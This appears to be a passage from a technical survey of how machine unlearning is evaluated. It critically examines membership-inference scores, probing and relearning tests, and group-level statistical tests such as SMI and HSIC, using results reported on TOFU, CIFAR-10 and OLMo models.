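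An average score can hide large differences between types of question. One model had learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, such as those asking for names or book titles. The test also can't detect overshooting, because step 4 cuts off any ratio above 1.

### Membership scores for text

The simplest membership score for a text is its average loss per token. But common phrases are easy to predict in any text, so averaging can hide the few words whose loss indicates whether the model was trained on the text.

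Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the k% least likely tokens. Suppose eight tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.9. The other two might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 if the model was trained on the sentence, and 0.01 and 0.002 if it wasn't. With k = 20, the score is −1.96 for the training sentence and −5.41 for the new one. The loss differs less, at 0.48 and 1.17, because it averages over all ten tokens.

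A variant, Min-K%++, first standardises each token's log-probability, using the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary at that position. Reisizadeh and colleagues report it for TOFU and treat lower scores as better. The original model scored −1.8, four existing unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and their method, PARS, scored −104.6. They count this as a success, but a model retrained without the forget set would be very unlikely to score so low on it, so PARS has probably overshot if the goal is to match retraining.

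MUSE's privacy score, PrivLeak, uses the retrained model as its reference:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

Each AUC measures how well Min-K% separates the forget set from texts that neither model was trained on. The ideal score is zero. If a higher AUC means that the forget set looks more like training data, a positive score indicates a remaining trace and a negative score indicates that unlearning went too far.

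The reference only partly corrects for differences between the two sets of texts. If the retrained AUC is 0.5, a model that forgot nothing can score as high as 1. If the retrained AUC is 0.8 because the forget set is easier to predict even without training on it, the highest possible score is 0.25. Testers should therefore report the retrained AUC next to PrivLeak.

For cases without a retrained model, Baluta and colleagues propose relative exposure. They compare the loss L(x) of a forgotten text with the losses of unrelated reference texts r, using the average of

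L(x) / (L(x) + L(r))

This is 0.5 when the losses are equal and lower when the model's loss on x is smaller. The value for a retrained model can be estimated by computing the same average on the original model for texts that are similar to x but were never in the training data. In tests on a translation model with 220 million parameters, this worked about as well as using a real retrained model. The substitution makes most sense for small forget sets, which have little effect on how the model handles similar texts.

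### Why attacks on pretraining data often fail

Membership attacks that use only the target model often do little better than guessing on pretraining data, partly because large models are typically trained on each text only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would help. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack with shadow models.

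LiRA did better than guessing, but not by much. With 128 shadow models for each attack and one pass through the data, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. The AUC was higher when models were trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

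Unlearning benchmarks are closer to the case where a model sees the same text repeatedly. Dorna and colleagues checked their metrics on TOFU models that had made five or ten passes over their training data, so membership attacks probably detect that data better than they would detect documents from pretraining.

An attack can correctly identify a training text that the model is very unlikely to recite. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be members, 713 were. For the most exposed of these, Hayes and colleagues estimate that someone would need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token passage.

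Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 with much simpler attacks, but many of them used dates to decide which texts were members. The WikiMIA benchmark, for instance, takes its members from Wikipedia before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. An attacker can therefore tell that a text about a 2024 event is a non-member without querying the model.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that removes such clues. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, and matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. An earlier benchmark set this limit at 80%, which allows non-members whose text is mostly in the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, and its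 AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

The table gives AUCs averaged over four model sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Mid-training is extra training on selected data after the main pretraining. The Zlib attack compares the model's loss on a text with how much file compression shrinks it.

| Attack | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
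| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, was the best of the 15 that need no labelled examples. The best attack trained on labelled examples also averaged 0.68. Attacks trained this way did worse on new kinds of text. The high mid-training scores come mainly from collections of mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other data.

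When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, far more than the difference between any two attacks in the table.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 of the available metrics on 60 models they trained on TOFU, half with the forget-set facts and half without. The facts appeared as the original questions, as paraphrases or as biographies, so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting format alone. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC for separating the two groups of models.

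The robustness test used about 400 unlearned models, altered in two ways. One was compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which shouldn't restore any knowledge. The other was training the models on the forget set for one pass. A metric loses points if its score shows more knowledge after compression, or if the score rises faster during the extra training than it does on a retrained model. Either result suggests that the metric missed knowledge that was still in the model before it was altered.

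Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test on 150 unlearned models with a rule that also penalises drops in score. Each pair of numbers in the table gives faithfulness first, then robustness.

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.86 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.95 / 0.38 |
| Loss attack | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.68 |
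| Min-K%++ attack | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| Logit lens | not tested | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Patching into the original model | not tested | 0.97 / 0.93 |

Extraction strength, which Dorna and colleagues found the most reliable overall, measures how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. It was the most faithful of the original 12 metrics, but it changed a lot after a little retraining on the forget set.

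The membership attacks were good at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from those that had not, but they were not robust. A model could pass a Min-K% test and then fail it after its weights were compressed. The attacks' robustness looks better in the second study partly because its formula penalizes the same change less. A score that doubles after compression gets a robustness of 0.50 under the first study's formula and 0.67 under the second's, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

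Both studies used one dataset and a 1-billion-parameter model. They also tested each metric's robustness only on models that counted as unlearned by that same metric, so the set of models differed between metrics. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

The choice of metrics can reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on memorisation, privacy and general ability. The privacy score measures how close the membership attacks' results are to those on a retrained model. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, came last with an overall score of 0.009. Without the privacy score, it came first with 0.87. It had removed far more than retraining would, scoring 0.97 for forgetting compared with the retrained model's 0.31, and its privacy score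 was 0.003.

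## What follows when a decoder succeeds or an attack fails

Researchers often conclude that a network has not forgotten its data when a decoder succeeds, and that it has forgotten the data when a membership inference attack fails. Both conclusions require further premises. The full argument from a decoder's success is as follows.

1. A decoder recovers the forgotten class from the unlearned model's features more often than the same decoder does from retrained models.
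2. A decoder can recover only information that the features carry.
3. The unlearned model's features therefore carry information about the class in a form that this decoder can use better than it could in a network trained without the forget set.
4. A network with such features has not forgotten the class.

Step 2 is the data-processing inequality. Step 3 follows if the difference is larger than the variation between retrained models. Step 4 is a decision about what "forgotten" should mean, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

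### The decoder's own labels

If a linear probe scores higher on the unlearned model than on retrained models, the probe's training labels alone can't explain the difference, because it gets the same labels in both cases. This mostly answers the objection that the probe may have learned the forgotten class from its own training set, which usually contains thousands of labelled images of that class.

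The features must be making those labels more useful. The original training may have left airplanes in their own cluster, or the unlearning method may have created one. For example, training on random labels could do this by making the network unsure only about airplanes. Either cluster would be a difference from a retrained network, but only the first would be left over from what the network originally learned.

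*Source-Free Class Relearning* tries to recover the class without using any images to retrain the network.

1. Generate random vectors the size of a feature vector and feed them to the output layer.
2. For each retained class, collect 500,000 vectors that the output layer assigns to it.
3. Keep the 500 most confident ones as examples of that class, and label the 500 least confident ones as the forgotten class.
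4. Train the output layer on these vectors with the rest of the network frozen, then test it on real images.

The table compares this with a linear probe, with results averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a deliberately incompetent one on the forget set, and DELETE is the method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*.

| Model | Linear probe | Recovery without images |
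|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 79.9% | 32.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.6% | 32.0% |
| SCRUB | 91.6% | 33.2% |
| Random labels | 89.7% | 71.6% |
| SalUn | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 92.4% | 96.2% |

Five of the methods have probe scores between 89% and 93%, but their recovery scores range from 32% to 96%. A probe score is therefore a poor guide to what someone with only the released model could recover. For the last four methods, the class can be recovered without labelled images. This holds even if the owner deletes the forgotten class's row from the output layer. When horses were the forgotten class and a random row replaced the deleted one, recovery was 95.1% for DELETE and 98.8% for Bad Teacher.

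High recovery still doesn't show that the original cluster survived. The procedure assigns low-confidence images to the forgotten class, and Bad Teacher lowers the network's confidence specifically on forgotten images. The network's average confidence was 0.26 on forgotten images that it assigned to retained classes, compared with 0.96 on retained images that it classified correctly. So the procedure may be detecting a trace of the unlearning itself.

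Low recovery is even harder to interpret. In a network made to forget horses with Bad Teacher, ordinary random vectors recovered 98.6% of the horses. When the researchers made every entry of the vectors positive, recovery fell to 0.1%, although the network and its features were the same. SCRUB's 33% recovery therefore doesn't contradict its probe score of 92%.

The procedure may also use some real data. An appendix describes choosing the best relearned model on a held-out validation set. If that set contained real images of the forgotten class, an attacker without such images might do somewhat worse.

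### Information the network does not use

A decoder can read information that the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They used iterative nullspace projection to remove a property, such as part of speech, from the model's features, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much the model relied on that property to predict words.

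This objection partly holds for unlearned classifiers. A network that never answers "airplane" does not use its information about airplanes to give that answer, though it may use that information to choose between "bird" and "ship".

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines unused information in a toy model that compresses many features into a smaller vector and then reconstructs them. If training can change only the reconstruction step, the compressed vector stays the same, so finding the suppressed feature there is expected. The losses for the other outputs can weaken that feature if training can also change the compression step.

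Whether the objection succeeds depends on what access people have to the network. If users see only its answers, and the leftover information doesn't affect those answers, the owner may reasonably say that the network has forgotten the class for that purpose. If the owner releases the weights, anyone with labelled images can fit a new output layer that uses the information. The (ε, δ) definition compares whole networks, so under that definition it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information.

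Amnesic probing removes information and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put information back instead. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on CIFAR-10, and made it unlearn birds.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They picked the 20 features that best indicated birds. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points and barely affected other classes. They then gave each bird image to both the original and the unlearned model, and changed each of the 20 features in the unlearned model to

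h = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

and let the remaining layers run. If the unlearned model now answered "bird", they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class and not deleted it.

At layer 9, this raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% after unlearning with random labels, from 6% to 100% after SCRUB, and from 0% to 72.8% after SalUn. But the formula copies the original model's values when α = 1, and Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the new value is 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, almost eight times the original.

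The evidence that the image shows a bird also comes from the original model. The experiment therefore tests whether the unlearned model's later layers still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", not whether the unlearned model produces such a signal itself. A control that amplified 20 randomly chosen features would help show how much of the effect is specific to birds, but Jang and colleagues don't report one.

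One method, EU-K, stayed at 0% in every layer they tested, and they count this as effective deletion. In its original design, EU-K resets the last few layers and retrains them on the retain set, leaving the earlier layers unchanged, so a probe on those earlier layers would recover birds exactly as well as before. The 0% more likely means that the new layers never learned to connect bird features with the answer "bird".

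### Features that any network would have

The third objection is that general-purpose features would make the class recoverable anyway. Step 1 accounts for this by requiring a score above the retrained baseline. If a probe recovers 70% of airplanes from an unlearned model and 77% from retrained ones, the result doesn't meet that requirement and the argument doesn't apply.

However, the retrained model has to be free of the class. Jang and colleagues' retrained model went from 0% to 99.6% at layer 9, almost the same as random labels. It never trained on CIFAR-10's birds, but it started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains many birds. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining from such a starting point does not delete the class. That is a fair criticism if the owner wants the network to lose the concept of a bird. But if the owner only has to remove the CIFAR-10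 pictures, the result shows that high restoration is not evidence against an unlearning method.

The conclusion also depends on how a study summarises the excess over retraining. *Source-Free Class Relearning* combines recovery and retained accuracy in a score from 0 to 1, subtracts the retrained model's score for the same class, and reports the largest difference among the classes. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the largest difference is +0.18, which suggests a remnant of the class, but the average over all ten classes is −0.01. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the method leaves no more of the class than retraining does, so the average is better evidence about the method in general.

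### Relearning from five images

A network that still encodes a class should relearn that class faster than a network that never learned it. Yong and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning their CIFAR-10 networks on just five of the forgotten airplane images. They counted the epochs until a network correctly classified at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
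|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not given |

The results for SSD and POUR-D support the argument from decoders. Models unlearned with these methods had probe scores well above the retrained model's. They also relearned airplanes sooner than the retrained model did and kept far more of their accuracy on other classes. Each method had only two or three successful runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

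SCRUB appeared to recover fastest, but its retain accuracy was zero, meaning it no longer classified any other images correctly. A network that labels every image "airplane" classifies every airplane correctly, whatever its features contain. Fine-tuning on five images of a single class encourages this, and even the retrained models lost about half their accuracy on other classes. Mixing some retained images into the fine-tuning set would make the number of epochs easier to interpret.

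The Amnesiac model never recovered under the relearning attack, although a probe could identify about three quarters of its airplanes. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled airplanes, and the attack used only five. If unlearning left the airplanes separate from other classes but widely scattered, five examples might not show where the rest lie. The attack's failure is reassuring about an attacker limited to five images and this training budget, but the probe's success means the information is still there.

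These experiments support step 3 better than step 4. A decoder that clearly beats the retrained baseline establishes a difference in the features, but whether anyone can exploit it depends on how many images they have and what they can change in the network.

### From a failed attack to "forgotten"

The argument from a failed membership attack is shorter.

1. If the network still carried traces of the forgotten examples, the attack would identify them better than chance.
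2. The attack does no better than chance.
3. The network therefore carries no traces of those examples.

The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false for every practical attack. An attack that barely works on the original model will also fail on an unlearned one, no matter how much of the forgotten data the unlearned model still encodes.

How much we can learn from a failed attack depends on how often the attack detects traces when they exist. Suppose half of all unlearned models still carry traces, and a strong attack flags 90% of these models and 5% of the clean ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the probability that the model is clean rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the attack flags only 10% of the models with traces, and still 5% of the clean ones, the probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

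A tester can estimate the detection rate by running the attack on models known to contain traces. The original model is the easiest case. Models retrained with part of the forget set left in are a harder and more useful test, because unlearning may leave only a faint trace. The tester can then conclude that traces above a certain strength are unlikely, which is a weaker claim than step 3 but has some support.

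### Examples that are neither members nor non-members

Even an attack that works very well on the original model may fail after unlearning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that forgotten examples lie in different positions in feature space from both members and non-members. Training lowers the loss on members and never directly acts on non-members, while unlearning often raises the loss on forgotten examples. An attack trained only on members and non-members may label forgotten examples as non-members, and the tester may mistake that error for forgetting.

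Sun and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the attack's error. In addition to the usual terms for training error and sample size, the bound contains

√(½ log r)

where r is the largest ratio between the density of the attack's training data and the density of the forgotten examples at any point in feature space. If the two distributions are identical, r is 1 and the term vanishes. If r is 2, the term is 0.59, which is already more than the 50% error of pure guessing.

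An upper bound shows only how large an error could be, not that the attack makes one, so it doesn't prove the unavoidable bias they claim. The claim about positions also can't hold for exact retraining with a randomly chosen forget set, because the forgotten examples are then ordinary unseen data. The problem does occur with approximate methods that overshoot, and attacks such as U-LiRA deal with it by learning from examples that other models have unlearned.

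Sun and colleagues propose instead to judge the forget set as a group. Let F_m, F_n and F_u be the distributions of features for members, non-members and forgotten examples. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), assumes that

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ)F_m + ρF_n

and reports ρ, a number between 0 and 1, as the degree of forgetting. One version chooses the ρ that best reproduces the covariance of the forgotten features. The other, SMI-M, uses a kernel to represent each distribution as an average vector μ, and picks the point on the line from μ_m to μ_n that is closest to μ_u:

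ρ = (μ_u − μ_m)·(μ_n − μ_m) / ‖μ_n − μ_m‖²

with values outside the range cut off at 0 or 1. For a simple case with one feature and no kernel, suppose that members average 5, non-members average 3 and forgotten examples average 3.5. Then ρ = (−1.5)(−2)/4 = 0.75.

SMI-M needs no shadow models. One audit on CIFAR-100 took 4.3 seconds, while training a single shadow model took about 41 minutes. The estimates stabilized with about 200 forgotten images, or 20 per class for ten classes.

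In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues retrained networks without a random 5% or 10% of the data, so the correct estimate was always 100%. Across six settings that differed in network, dataset or share of data removed, SMI-M's estimates ranged from 89.8% to 94.0%, LiRA's from 83.5% to 90.5% and RULI's from 73.1% to 89.9%. SMI-M was the most accurate of the three in every setting, but a tool that always reported 100% would have been more accurate still.

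The results for approximate methods are more informative because their estimates vary. With 5% of CIFAR-100 removed from a ResNet-18, SMI-M gave 89.8% for retraining, 76.3% for SCRUB, 63.0% for fine-tuning and 32.5% for Fisher forgetting. The reference point for the three approximate methods is therefore 89.8%, not 100%.

The estimate is also sensitive to the kernel width. On the retrained CIFAR-100 network, cutting the width to a quarter of its usual value changed the estimate from 89.8% to 24.4%. Sun and colleagues recommend the width that worked best on networks that had forgotten everything, but it may not be best for detecting partial forgetting.

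### Are forgotten examples a mixture?

The equation behind SMI models the forget set as a mixture of examples that look exactly like members and examples that look exactly like non-members. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that forgotten examples are unlike both. If they form a third group, no value of ρ describes them correctly.

In the one-feature example, an average of 3.5 could mean that a quarter of the images still look like members and the rest look unseen, or that every image has moved three quarters of the way. The estimate from averages is 0.75 in both cases, but the first leaves a quarter of the images fully exposed. The variance of the feature can distinguish the two cases. If members and non-members each have a variance of 1, the mixture has a variance of 1.75, while a uniform shift leaves it at 1. A kernel can detect this difference, but SMI-M still summarises the result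 in a single number.

Overshooting is a worse problem. If unlearning pushes the average down to 1, below the non-members' average of 3, the formula gives ρ = 2. SMI-M caps ρ at 1, which counts as perfect forgetting, although the forgotten examples are now as far from the non-members as the members are.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption can fail. When an attacker used adversarial examples to fake the unlearning, their estimate of ρ went far above 10, and they suggest such a value could serve as a warning. This works only if the tester sees the value before the cut-off. A tester should also report how well the best mixture fits, and how well it fits for retrained models.

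### Testing whole subsets

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another group-level test in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*. They reason that training examples jointly shape a network's weights, so the network's outputs for those examples, unlike its outputs for unseen examples, should depend on one another.

1. Take a subset of the forget set, such as 1,000 images, and split it at random into two halves.
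2. Pair each image in one half with an image in the other, and measure the dependence between the two sets of features.
3. Shuffle the pairs 200 times to get a distribution of scores.
4. Do the same for a subset of the retained images and a subset of test images.
5. Call the forgotten subset "unseen" if its distribution is closer to the test subset's than to the retained subset's.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence. It is high if, whenever two images in one half have similar features, their partners in the other half do too.

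The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 after a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed. Unroll estimates how the forget set changed the weights and reverses that change. The last column is the share of 1,000-image forgotten subsets that the test classified as unseen, using features from the last layer before the output.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Membership attack score | Subsets called unseen |
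|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity method | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

Unroll matches retraining on the membership attack, but almost all of its forgotten subsets still look like training data, so the attack's failure doesn't indicate forgetting. Ordinary accuracy already suggested a problem, since Unroll classified 99.2% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model only 93.3%.

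The result for random labels is harder to explain. This method also left forget accuracy more than five points above retraining, yet the subset test classified 83% of its subsets as unseen. Either the network has lost its traces of these images but still classifies them unusually well, or the test is responding to something other than those traces.

The shuffling suggests the latter. After a shuffle, each image has an arbitrary partner, so no real pairing is left for the test to detect. If s₁ and s₂ are the average kernel similarities between images within each half, and each half has n images, the average HSIC over all shuffles is approximately

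(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) / n

This depends only on how varied the features are within each half. With average similarities of 0.60 for training images and 0.65 for test images, the scores would be 0.160/n and 0.123/n, a clear difference that doesn't come from dependence between examples. Training images probably score higher because the network separates their classes more cleanly. An unlearning method could then pass by making the network separate the forget set's classes slightly less cleanly, and training on random labels might do that.

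The test can still help tell seen from unseen subsets in practice. On CIFAR-10 networks retrained with 10% of the data removed, its F1 score was 0.95 for subsets of 1,000 images, compared with 0.70 for maximum mean discrepancy, the distance SMI-M relies on. But its F1 score was 0.66 for a smaller convolutional network. It was also unreliable after the sparsity method, scoring 0.59 on subsets whose status was known, so the 54% in the table means little. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of reference images matters, and that the test may not distinguish deliberate unlearning from general damage to the network.

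Both group-level tests require the forget set to resemble unseen data, which is stricter than requiring an attack to fail. But they can miss a few strongly memorised examples. If 990 images in a subset look unseen and the other ten are still strongly memorised, the overall result will hardly change. Sun and colleagues concede that their method is weaker than an attack with shadow models for a single example, so checking that one photograph has been deleted on request still requires a per-example attack.
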